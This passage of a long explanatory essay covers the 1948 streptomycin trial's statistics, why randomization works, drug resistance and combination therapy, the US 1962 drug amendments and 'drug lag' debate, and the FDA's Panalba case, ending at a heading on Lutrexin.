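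Armitage thinks Hill almost certainly checked the result with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the drug made no difference. Of the 107 patients, 18 had died, 4 in the streptomycin group and 14 in the control group. Equal death rates would have meant about 9.3 and 8.7 deaths. The statistician squares the gap between each observed and expected count and divides by the expected count. Adding the results for deaths and survivors in both groups gives 7.38. If streptomycin had no effect, chance would produce a total at least that large in about 7 trials out of 1,000. A more cautious version of the test, which Armitage does not recommend here, gives 6.04, or about 14 in 1,000.

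The test shows that chance was an unlikely explanation, but the size of the benefit was uncertain. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points, so doctors might have needed to treat as few as 3 patients or as many as 17 to prevent one death.

Kerantzas and Jacobs report X-ray figures that, like the death counts, favored streptomycin. But most patients on the drug still had living tuberculosis bacilli in their sputum after six months, even when their lungs looked better.

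Streptomycin also caused harm. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that 65% of the patients who received it had problems with the vestibular system, the part of the inner ear that controls balance. Crofton recalls giddiness, nausea and vomiting, but says doctors did not consider any patient's reaction severe enough to stop treatment.

The larger disappointment was drug resistance. *Addressing the Challenges of Tuberculosis* notes that patients improved most in the first three months and that many then deteriorated as their bacilli became resistant. The MRC had planned to give streptomycin every day for six months but cut the course to four. Between the sixth and twelfth months, eight more patients in the streptomycin group died, about 16% of those still alive at six months, compared with about a quarter of the surviving control patients. The treated group therefore kept a lower death rate through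 the first year, although the gap narrowed in the second six months.

The MRC continued to follow the patients, and *A five-year assessment of patients in a controlled trial of streptomycin* (Fox, Sutherland and Daniels, 1954) reported the results. By then, resistance to the drug had removed much of the early benefit. Streptomycin given alone had delayed many deaths without preventing them, which a six-month trial could not have shown.

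### Why chance assignment works whatever the mechanism

Each patient has two possible outcomes, which statisticians write as Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Each outcome can be recorded as 1 for death or 0 for survival. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because a patient who receives the drug cannot also go without it. But a trial can estimate the average effect, which is the average of Y(1) across all the patients minus the average of Y(0).

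Consider four imaginary patients. Patient A will live only with the drug, patient B will die either way, and patients C and D will live either way. If all four took the drug, one would die, and if none took it, two would die. The drug therefore lowers the death rate by 25 points on average. An investigator who does not know any of this gives the drug to two patients chosen by chance. There are six equally likely choices:

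| Patients given the drug | Deaths on the drug | Deaths without it | Difference in death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +50 points |
| A and C | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −50 points |
| A and D | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −50 points |
| B and C | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| B and D | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −100 points |

The six differences average −25 points, which is the true average effect, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. This holds for any number of patients, because everyone has the same chance of receiving the drug. Averaged over all possible draws, the treated group's death rate equals the rate if everyone took the drug, and the control group's equals the rate if nobody did.

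The calculation is the same whether the drug saves patient A by killing bacilli, by strengthening A's defenses or in some way nobody has thought of. The investigator also does not need to know that B is the sickest, or why. Matthews quotes Fisher's remark that randomization "relieves the experimenter from the anxiety" of weighing the countless causes that might disturb the data.

A doctor who chose which patients got the drug could easily get a misleading result. If the doctor always chose C and D because they looked strong enough to tolerate the drug, every such trial would overstate the benefit fourfold. Enrolling more patients and choosing among them the same way would not help, because the error comes from how the doctor chooses.

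Chance assignment can also give a badly wrong answer in a single small trial. If A and B happened to receive the drug, it would appear to kill people. Such errors are rarer and smaller in larger groups. With the 107 patients in the streptomycin trial, the typical chance error was about 7 percentage points, so a difference of 20 points was unlikely if the drug had no effect.

Randomization makes the groups comparable only at the start. If nurses then look after one group better, the difference in deaths includes the effect of the nursing. This matters here because the control patients were usually in different wards. Counting deaths takes little judgment, so it is harder to bias than a doctor's impression of whether a patient feels better.

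### What the average leaves out

An average does not show how many patients the drug helped and how many it harmed. Death rates would differ by 20 percentage points if streptomycin saved 20 patients in every 100 and killed none, or if it saved 30 and killed 10 who would otherwise have lived. Comparing death counts could not distinguish the two cases. To rule out the second, doctors had to look for signs of fatal poisoning in individual patients, which requires some knowledge of how drugs injure people.

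A doctor treating one patient usually has to assume that the average effect applies reasonably well to that person. Senn (2004) discusses a related idea that statisticians call additivity, the hope that a treatment's effect is nearly constant on some suitable scale. If streptomycin cut every patient's risk of death by the same proportion, it would save more lives among very ill patients than among mildly ill ones. A large enough trial can provide some evidence for such a pattern by comparing different kinds of patients, but 107 patients were too few to make many of those comparisons.

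The average effect was also measured only in the trial's patients, who were young, severely ill and confined to bed. Doctors who gave streptomycin to a 60-year-old man with a slow infection had to infer from biology, and later from experience, that the drug would act on his bacilli in much the same way.

The trial also did not settle how to treat tuberculosis in general. *Unravelling the 'Tangled Web'* (2015), a history of the drug treatment of tuberculosis in Britain, describes how drugs, bed rest and chest surgery overlapped during the late 1940s and 1950s. Because both groups stayed in bed, the MRC's comparison could not show whether bed rest helped. Crofton and his Scottish colleagues later tested bed rest in a separate randomized trial and found no evidence that it helped patients on drug treatment.

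A trial also doesn't count harms to people outside it. A patient whose bacilli have become resistant can infect someone who has never taken the drug. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that by the time doctors began combining three drugs, about 1% to 3% of cases were resistant to any given one of them before treatment.

A drug may cause a rare harm that no patient in a trial suffers, and a simple rule estimates how common such a harm could be. Suppose the drug harms a proportion p of patients. The chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest plausible rate of harm by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, np ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

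For the 55 patients on streptomycin, 3/n is about 5%, so a side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 20 could by chance have appeared in none of them. With 1,000 patients on a drug, the bound is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. Investigators would need about 15,000 patients without a single case to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 5,000.

The rule works best for harms that almost never occur without the drug. If a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, some patients in both groups will have one anyway, and investigators must detect a small excess, which usually takes more patients than the rule gives. Knowing how the drug works can help doctors decide which organs to watch, but it cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

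### How mechanistic evidence chose the drug and its partner

The MRC could run its trial without knowing how streptomycin killed bacilli, but it needed a reason to test that drug, and that reason came from laboratory research. Selman Waksman, who led the work at Rutgers, had been systematically searching soil microbes for substances that stop bacteria from growing. An earlier find, actinomycin, was too toxic to animals and had no noted effect on the tuberculosis bacillus. In a test tube, streptomycin was 50 times more effective at killing the bacillus than streptothricin, another of his discoveries, and it was also less toxic to animals. Feldman and Hinshaw then showed that it held back tuberculosis in guinea pigs, which are highly susceptible to the disease.

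This mechanistic evidence did not show that a safe dose would reach enough bacilli in a human lung. But Waksman's soil samples contained far more substances than anyone could have tested on patients, and the experiments narrowed down which ones to try.

Mechanistic evidence was more useful after the trial, when doctors had to understand why streptomycin worked in the first months and then stopped working. Bacteriologists measured how many of a patient's bacilli could survive the drug. In one patient, Marjorie Pyle found about 1 resistant bacillus in 88,750 at the start of treatment and 1 in 367 after five weeks. Denny Mitchison, the bacteriologist at the Brompton Hospital, found that resistant bacilli increased steadily even while the total number in the sputum was falling. He and Crofton published *Streptomycin Resistance in Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (1948) six weeks after the MRC's report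 on the trial.

The likely explanation was selection. A few bacilli were resistant before treatment began. Streptomycin killed the others, and the resistant ones multiplied until they made up most of the infection. The patient therefore improved at first, then relapsed with a disease the drug could no longer treat.

If that was right, a second drug should help even if it was no stronger than the first, because bacilli resistant to one drug would usually be vulnerable to the other. Kerantzas and Jacobs illustrate this with figures for severe disease, in which a patient may carry between 100 million and 10 billion bacilli. If about 1 bacillus in 100,000 resists any given drug, between 1,000 and 100,000 of them will resist streptomycin before the first injection. If resistance to each drug arises independently, only 1 in 10 billion will resist two drugs, so the patient will probably carry one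 such bacillus at most. For three drugs the figure is 1 in 10¹⁵, and the patient will almost certainly carry none.

The second drug also came from reasoning about mechanism. Jörgen Lehmann, who worked with the pharmaceutical company Ferrosan, had read that salicylate, a chemical relative of aspirin, made tuberculosis bacilli consume more oxygen. He guessed that the bacilli were using the salicylate in some important process, and that an altered version might block that process. After screening more than 50 related compounds, he chose para-aminosalicylic acid, or PAS. Kerantzas and Jacobs suggest that this may be the first example of rational drug design, in which a chemist starts from a theory about a biological process and looks for a compound to interfere with it.

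The MRC tested the combination in another randomized trial, reported in *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950). Kerantzas and Jacobs report that resistance to streptomycin appeared in 70% of cases after 120 days on streptomycin alone, but in at most 9% of cases on both drugs. The theory of resistance had suggested the treatment, and the trial showed that it worked in patients.

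A further MRC trial compared doses of PAS. Five grams a day was enough to improve patients' condition in the short term, but after five months 41% of patients on that dose had resistant bacilli, compared with 7% on 20 grams. Investigators who looked only at short-term recovery might have chosen the smaller dose and exposed patients to the relapses seen in the first trial. Resistance was a surrogate endpoint, and doctors could trust it because they had already seen patients deteriorate as resistance developed.

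Doctors later added a third drug, isoniazid, and relapse rates fell as low as 4% in some groups treated for one to two years. Crofton's team in Edinburgh combined the trial results with close study of drug resistance in individual patients, and reported curing all of its patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. Other doctors did not believe the figures for several years.

The doctors who designed these treatments understood how resistant bacilli spread through an infection, but in 1948 nobody knew what streptomycin did inside a single bacillus. Biochemists later showed that it acts on the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins.

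## The 1962 drug law and its requirement of controlled evidence

In October 1962, fourteen years after the report on the streptomycin trial, Congress made controlled studies a condition of selling a new drug in the United States. A company now had to show that its drug was effective as well as safe, and it had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Far fewer new drugs appeared in the following years, and critics have blamed the law for depriving patients of useful treatments.

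### From drug prices to drug effectiveness

The law began as an attack on high prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), the best-known economic study of the law, summarizes the complaint that a company could make a small change to an existing drug, patent the result, and sell it at a high price with exaggerated claims. In this account, doctors had little reason to be skeptical because they had little independent information about new drugs and did not pay for them.

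A former medical director of a drug company told the subcommittee that most industries must live on their successes, but drug companies "market so many of their failures". By the time doctors found out, he said, the company had newer products ready. Academic pharmacologists, including Louis Lasagna of Johns Hopkins University, complained that companies often had no sound evidence that their drugs worked. This made effectiveness part of an inquiry about prices, since patients who bought a useless drug wasted their money, whatever the price.

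Kefauver's bill lacked support in the Senate until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative often taken for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A front-page Washington Post story made a heroine of Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who had refused to clear the drug, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *A Century of Medical Product Regulation*. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 Americans had nevertheless taken it in an unregulated trial, and FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 American cases of birth defects linked to it.

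Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had used the 1938 law to keep it off the market. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it, because it worked as a sedative. The disaster explains why Congress tightened the rules for experimental drugs, but the 1962 law's main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, came from Kefauver's hearings. The law left out the price controls he had proposed.

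### What counts as substantial evidence

The US *Drug Amendments of 1962* kept the four existing grounds on which the government had to refuse a drug and added two: false or misleading labeling, and "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug would have the effect its maker claimed.

The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", conducted by experts with the training and experience to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. The results must allow such experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will do what its label says.

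Under this definition, a doctor's report that patients seemed to improve was no longer enough. Laboratory work alone was not enough either, because some of the investigations had to be clinical, meaning they studied patients. The definition required that qualified experts could reasonably conclude that a drug worked, but not that every expert agree.

The company also had some control over what it had to prove, because officials judged the drug against the claims on its label. A drug did not have to work better than its rivals or have a large effect. If the label said only that a drug lowered blood pressure, the company did not have to show that it prevented strokes.

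The statute does not mention randomization, placebos or blinding. A "well-controlled" study could in principle have given the drug to every other patient, or compared new patients with similar patients treated earlier. The FDA did not spell out what it would accept until 1970, when it issued rules during its review of older drugs.

The statute does not mention a drug's mechanism. A company could submit evidence about how its drug worked, and a reviewer might find it persuasive, but even a complete explanation could not replace studies in patients.

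### The end of approval by silence

Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if officials did not act on its application by the deadline. The 1962 law prohibited companies from shipping a new drug across state lines unless the government had approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agreed to a longer period. The company then had 30 days to ask for the hearing, which had to begin within another 90 days.

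When the FDA missed one of these deadlines, the drug no longer went on the market automatically, so Peltzman describes the law as having removed the time limit. The National Academies describe a shift in the burden of proof away from the FDA. Companies had formally carried that burden already, but now even a company with good evidence could lose months or years of sales while it waited.

The law also made approval easier to reverse. Companies had to keep records of what happened to patients after a drug was approved and report to the government as its rules required. Officials had to withdraw a drug's approval if the new and old information together no longer provided substantial evidence that it worked. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department then included the FDA, could suspend an approval before any hearing, but could not delegate that power.

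### Consent and oversight in human trials

Before 1962, companies could distribute experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as the label identified them as experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*. The new law let the Secretary require animal tests and other preclinical research before anyone gave a drug to people. The Secretary could also require investigators to sign an agreement to supervise every patient and not to pass the drug to other doctors.

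The Secretary could choose whether to impose those conditions, but had to impose one about consent. Investigators had to certify that they would tell people, including those in control groups, that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. The law excused investigators who considered consent "not feasible" or thought that seeking it would be against the patient's interests. The MRC's doctors, who had not told the streptomycin patients that they were in a trial, might well have claimed this exception.

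Companies also had to send the FDA their plans for clinical tests, and the agency could stop a study or order changes to it. If a planned study had no control group, an official could object before the company spent years on it. This early review probably influenced the quality of evidence as much as the final decision did, since a reviewer cannot add a control group to a finished trial.

### Why the FDA asked for two trials

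The law uses the plural "investigations". According to a 2026 Federal Register notice, the usual interpretation was that a company needed two adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, a convention that Congress relaxed in 1997 and the FDA has recently moved further away from.

The convention makes it much harder for a useless drug to succeed by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, give the usual threshold for a single trial as 2.5%, which means that a drug with no effect has a 0.025 chance of passing. If two trials are independent, the chance that it passes both is:

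0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

The chance that an approved drug is useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time, a common target.

| Rule | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass | Working drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 22.5 | 80 | 20 |
| Two trials | 0.6 | 64 | 36 |

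With one trial, about 22% of the drugs that pass are useless. With two, the share falls below 1%, but the number of working drugs that fail rises from 20 to 36. Companies can lose fewer working drugs by enrolling more patients, which costs money and usually takes longer.

The calculation also assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it ran ten trials of a useless drug, the chance that the drug would pass at least two is about 2.5%, the same as the chance that it would pass a single trial if tested only once. FDA reviewers can guard against this because the company must submit full reports of its investigations, including those that failed.

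A second trial gives little protection against a mistake that both trials share. Suppose a useless drug causes a dry mouth, so patients can guess that they are taking it, and those who guess correctly report feeling better. If this bias gives the drug a 50% chance of passing each trial, it has a 25% chance of passing both. A second trial also doesn't fix a poor endpoint. Two careful trials may show that a drug shrinks tumors without showing whether patients live longer.

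A second trial with a different design may avoid the errors of the first. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* quotes the FDA's 2019 view that two trials, especially "with complementary design", are more convincing than one.

### Lost and delayed drugs

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

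Fewer new drugs could have been good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman tested this with sales data. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug should have started high and dropped as doctors learned the truth. He found only a slight drop in demand over four years. For one year's new drugs, he estimated that patients gained $43 million in the first year and wasted only $0.4 million.

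He concluded that the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. After subtracting the money saved on ineffective drugs, he compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and popularized the term "drug lag" for American delays. By his figures, which Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Peltzman thought even this comparison understated the law's effect, because most of Britain's new drugs came from firms that also sold in the United States. The cost of meeting American rules could stop these firms from developing a drug for either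 country.

Research also became slower and more expensive. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at $24 million, 10 to 20 times the early-1960s cost. Development time grew from a couple of years to most of a decade.

### How much of the loss the law caused

The number of new drugs was already falling before the law passed. By Peltzman's own count, it dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before passage. The later average of about 16 is two-fifths below 27, but three-fifths below the 1951–62 average.

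Peltzman answered this with a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model accounted for nearly all of the decline before 1962 and predicted a recovery to about 41 drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. But he had fitted the model to only 15 years of data, so his estimate of the law's effect depends on an unobserved recovery that a small model predicted.

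Thalidomide may also have reduced the number of new drugs by making companies, doctors and officials more cautious, even without a new law. But thalidomide had been sold in Britain too, and had injured children there, yet Britain's output of new drugs held up better than America's. The law therefore probably did reduce the number of new drugs in the United States, although by how much is uncertain.

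### Whether the lost drugs were worth having

Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs had little value. Combination products are the clearest case. The American Medical Association criticized them extensively in its 1971 drug guide, usually because only one ingredient helped with a given symptom. Peltzman left them out of his main estimate and assumed their net benefit was zero.

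The same guide also gives the law's defenders some support on new compounds. Peltzman sorted its ratings and put 8 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 (10%) in his "not effective" group, but only 2 of the 94 from 1964–70 (2%). The group included drugs whose value was unproven for some uses. He was not convinced by the drop, because about 7 times in 100, chance alone could produce a difference in the ratings as large as the one he found.

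The choices of other buyers with expert advice gave his view more support. Hospitals, which often had committees to choose their drugs, were slow to adopt the new drugs of 1960–62, but after four years those drugs had nearly as large a share of the hospital market as of the ordinary market. The committees that chose drugs for public assistance patients in Illinois were about as likely to list drugs from before the law as drugs from after it, and California's list favored the older drugs.

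The deeper disagreement is about whether doctors can learn from experience that a drug does not work. Peltzman's sales figures are evidence of benefit only if doctors can, and the pharmacologists who wanted controlled trials believed that they often cannot. By Peltzman's test, steady sales of sanocrysin, the gold compound once used against tuberculosis, would have seemed to prove that it worked. His evidence from hospitals has the same weakness if the committees relied on the same kind of experience.

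Counts of delayed drugs have a similar problem, because they treat every delay as a loss. In 1961, such a count would have included thalidomide, which was on sale in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman's main estimate also left out drug safety, though he reported that a separate analysis of unusually harmful or beneficial drugs made the law look worse.

In later economic research, *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Companies had tested the leading vaccines in randomized trials with tens of thousands of people, so this is a good argument for speeding up testing and review without dropping controlled evidence.

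### Setting the threshold by disease

A regulator can err by approving a useless drug (a Type I error) or rejecting a useful one (a Type II error). The usual threshold limits a useless drug's chance of approval to 2.5%, whether the drug is meant for a deadly cancer or a mild complaint. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that such thresholds came from industries like manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than denying a dying patient a good drug.

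They proposed choosing the threshold and the size of the trial together, to make the expected harm to patients as small as possible:

expected harm = p₀c₁(Nα + n) + p₁c₂N(β + γn)

Here p₀ is the probability that the drug is useless and p₁ the probability that it works. N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each group of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a useful one is β. The harm to each patient from side effects is c₁, and the harm from going without a useful drug is c₂. The last term, γn, is the harm from delay, which grows as the trial enrolls more patients.

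They estimated c₂ from American data on deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug and assumed that half of the drugs tested work. Some of the resulting thresholds were:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
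| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), recommends thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual threshold for a single trial is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. But when the FDA requires two trials, a useless drug has only a 0.0625% chance of passing both, which is much stricter than the recommended threshold even for prostate cancer.

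The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten worked, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer under the same formula would fall from about 28% to about 4%, because most of the extra drugs approved under a looser rule would be useless. The formula also leaves out the money patients spend on useless drugs and the chance that companies will try less hard to find good drugs if bad ones can be approved.

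The case for a looser standard of evidence in deadly diseases is still strong, since a patient with no other treatment has less to lose from a useless drug. How much looser it should be depends on how often new drugs for that disease work, and regulators can estimate that only from earlier trials that were strict enough to show whether the drugs worked.

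## The Panalba case and the review of older drugs

The 1962 law also applied to many medicines already on sale. Manufacturers had two years to gather evidence that these drugs worked, after which the FDA could withdraw any that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. One of the first big fights was over Panalba, an antibiotic that thousands of doctors prescribed. The FDA won, and during the dispute it defined a controlled study in writing for the first time.

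### Thirty panels

Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 new-drug applications take effect, and some 4,000 of the drugs were still on the market, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). Companies also sold thousands of close copies without filing applications for them. The FDA's reviewers were fully occupied with new applications, so in June 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to review the older drugs. The Academy set up 30 panels, each with six experts in one field of treatment. The panels spent two years reviewing about 4,000 formulations from 237 firms.

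The panels judged each claim on a label, so one product could receive several ratings. These included "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "effective but", which meant that the drug worked but the panel had a reservation. The Delaware federal district court's opinion in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970) reports that the panels found about 7% of the drugs, or roughly 280 formulations, to be ineffective or ineffective as fixed combinations. Most of the others got an intermediate or mixed rating.

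The 7% figure leaves out the many drugs that had support for only some of their claims. But the FDA explained in the Panalba case that "ineffective" meant there was no substantial evidence for the claimed effect, not that a trial had shown the drug to fail.

### Two antibiotics in one capsule

Panalba combined tetracycline, which works against a broad range of infections, with novobiocin, which is used more narrowly against staphylococci. The Upjohn Company of Kalamazoo, Michigan, began selling it in 1957. A separate law for antibiotics required the FDA to certify them batch by batch. The agency had certified Panalba as safe and effective, a decision it was reversing in the late 1960s.

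The idea behind the combination was plausible. Two antibiotics may kill more kinds of bacteria than one, and the second may work on bacteria that resist the first, as doctors had found with streptomycin and PAS. Studies on cultured bacteria suggested that tetracycline and novobiocin also worked well together. The capsule was convenient too, because a doctor could prescribe it without first identifying the bacterium causing the illness.

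Panalba's sales were running at $1.5 million a month in 1968, according to *FDA and Panalba*, a news article in Science (Mintz, 1969). Upjohn claimed that 23,000 doctors prescribed the drug regularly and that patients had taken 750 million doses. Panalba and six related products brought in more than $30 million a year, over 12% of the company's drug sales. Other companies also had reason to worry, since 83 of the 200 most popular prescription products were fixed combinations.

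Five of the Academy's panels reviewed antibiotic combinations, and all 30 members agreed that the combinations should come off the market. Nobody doubted that tetracycline worked, but the panels objected that no adequate controlled study showed that patients did better when they also took novobiocin.

The panel that reviewed novobiocin as a single drug reported that safer and more effective drugs had "virtually eliminated the need for novobiocin" (quoted in Federal Register, 2011). Most of the panel's members wanted the oral form withdrawn, but the FDA kept it on sale for serious infections that less toxic drugs could not treat. The agency withdrew approval of the capsules in 2009 at the request of Pfizer, which by then owned the product and had stopped selling it.

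### What patients and doctors experienced

Herbert Ley, the head of the FDA, told a Senate subcommittee that about one in five patients who took the novobiocin in Panalba would have an allergic reaction, usually a rash. A smaller number suffered severe but temporary liver damage, and a few developed blood disorders. Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among Panalba users, 11 of them from blood disorders. The true number may have been higher, because doctors report only some of the harm drugs cause.

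Few doctors would have seen any of these deaths. If the 12 patients had 12 different doctors, only about 1 in 1,900 of the regular prescribers lost a patient this way. Doctors saw many patients recover on Panalba, but they could not tell whether those patients had needed the novobiocin.

In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies from 1960 and earlier. FDA rules had required the company to submit such material in 1964 and again in 1966, but it had not. In one double-blind trial of 50 people with pneumonia, Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone, though a trial of that size could have missed a modest advantage. Other studies found lower blood levels of each antibiotic when it was taken in Panalba than when it was taken alone, and sometimes no novobiocin reached the blood at all. According to Mintz, Upjohn explained that "no valid conclusions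 could be drawn" from these studies.

The blood tests weakened the laboratory case for the combination. Experimenters can choose the concentration of each antibiotic in a dish, but the concentration in a patient depends on how much the body absorbs. Upjohn's products contained half the usual dose of novobiocin, which may have been enough to cause a rash but too little to treat an infection.

### Upjohn's resistance

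The FDA announced in December 1968 that it planned to remove Panalba, and it eventually gave Upjohn about five months to submit evidence. The company answered that it had no new controlled data and that a proper study would be costly and take about two years. Instead, Upjohn and E. R. Squibb, which sold another combination drug at risk of removal, asked doctors to write to the FDA. Almost 3,500 letters supported the products, some in wording the companies had suggested, and ten supported the agency.

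On May 1, 1969, Ley told Upjohn that he was ending certification, which would make further sales illegal. The company appealed to his superior, Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, asking for a formal hearing and to keep Panalba on sale in the meantime. Just starting a hearing could take four months, in which Upjohn would sell about $6 million of the drug at the 1968 rate. Finch told the FDA on the morning of May 9 that there must be a hearing. He dropped the demand that afternoon, soon after he learned that a congressional investigator would see the files.

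Upjohn then sued in its home city. The judge ruled that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but he barred the FDA from stopping sales until the agency had answered Upjohn's objections. The FDA answered them and issued its final order in September. Upjohn appealed that order to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

The company relied on 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA could identify only three studies of the drugs that were even partly controlled. In its order, reprinted in the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the agency also explained how a study with a control group can still go wrong. Researchers had compared tetracycline with Albamycin-T, another Upjohn product containing the same two antibiotics as Panalba, in patients with bronchitis. Nine of the 60 patients on the combination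 were having their first attack, compared with 3 of the 63 on tetracycline alone. First attacks probably clear up more easily, which gave the combination an unfair advantage. The researchers had not explained clearly how they assigned patients, and their table of results left out 20 of the 143 people in the study.

The court ruled for the FDA in February 1970, holding that commercial success and wide acceptance among doctors did not by themselves amount to substantial evidence. To explain why, it quoted Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the streptomycin trial. Hill had observed that "there is no magical safety in numbers" in medicine, where one generation bleeds its patients and the next scoffs at bleeding.

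Upjohn asked for a delay while it appealed again. The FDA had just reported another death, which it blamed on Panalba. Upjohn blamed a different company's drug. The judges said they could not determine the cause and refused the delay. The Supreme Court also refused a delay on March 9, 1970, in *Upjohn Co. v. Finch*, and Panalba soon left the market.

### What counts as a controlled study

The FDA published its first definition of an adequate and well-controlled study in September 1969, on the same day as the final Panalba order. In January 1970 the federal court in Delaware struck the definition down because the agency had not invited comments on it. The FDA then asked for comments and issued a revised rule in May. Its successor is section 314.126 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

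The 1969 text required a written plan that stated the study's purpose and explained how the investigators would confirm that patients had the disease. The investigators had to assign patients to groups "without bias", but the text did not require random assignment. They also had to document that the groups were comparable, limit bias in their observations and describe their statistical methods.

Nor did every study need a placebo group. The 1969 version accepted three kinds of control and the 1970 version four. The FDA now lists five, with no general preference among them:

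- **Placebo:** some patients take an inactive copy of the drug.
- **Dose comparison:** patients take different doses, and a larger effect at higher doses is a sign that the drug works.
- **No treatment:** some patients get nothing, not even a placebo.
- **Active treatment:** some patients take a drug that doctors already know to be effective, which is useful when it would be wrong to leave them untreated.
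- **Historical:** investigators compare their patients with records of similar patients from the past.

A trial that compares a new drug with an older one (an active control) can mislead when the results are similar. If 70% of patients recover on each drug, both drugs may have worked, or 70% might have recovered without either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) therefore requires investigators who want to show that two drugs are similar to explain why the drugs should count as effective in that study, for example by citing earlier trials in which the older drug beat a placebo.

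Historical controls are weaker still, because past patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) usually reserves them for special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable death rates, or drugs with an obvious effect, such as general anesthetics. The MRC's doctors had relied on this kind of comparison when they gave streptomycin for tuberculous meningitis. In his order, Ley suggested that Upjohn could have tested Panalba in a similar way, by choosing one disease with a well-known course and comparing patients on the combination with the known response to each antibiotic alone.

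The rules were much less flexible about evidence without a comparison. The 1969 version rejected uncontrolled studies altogether. The 1970 version allowed careful uncontrolled studies to support a claim, but not as its only basis, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports or "random experience."

Most of Upjohn's case failed under these rules. The FDA accepted that the laboratory results were suggestive, but nobody had connected them with patients' outcomes. The 750 million doses showed only that doctors liked Panalba. The letters recorded recoveries, but there was no way to know how the same patients would have done on tetracycline alone.

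The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, argued that Congress had meant to protect any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected this argument in October 1970. The Senate committee that wrote the definition had expected experts to disagree and did not want a drug to fail just because most of them doubted it. But the experts who favored the drug needed adequate controlled studies to support their view.

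The association also said that testing most of the older drugs would waste money and that there were too few investigators to do it. This was a better argument, because a company may decide that an old drug earns too little to justify a new trial, and patients can then lose a medicine that works.

### Lutrexin and the Supreme Court

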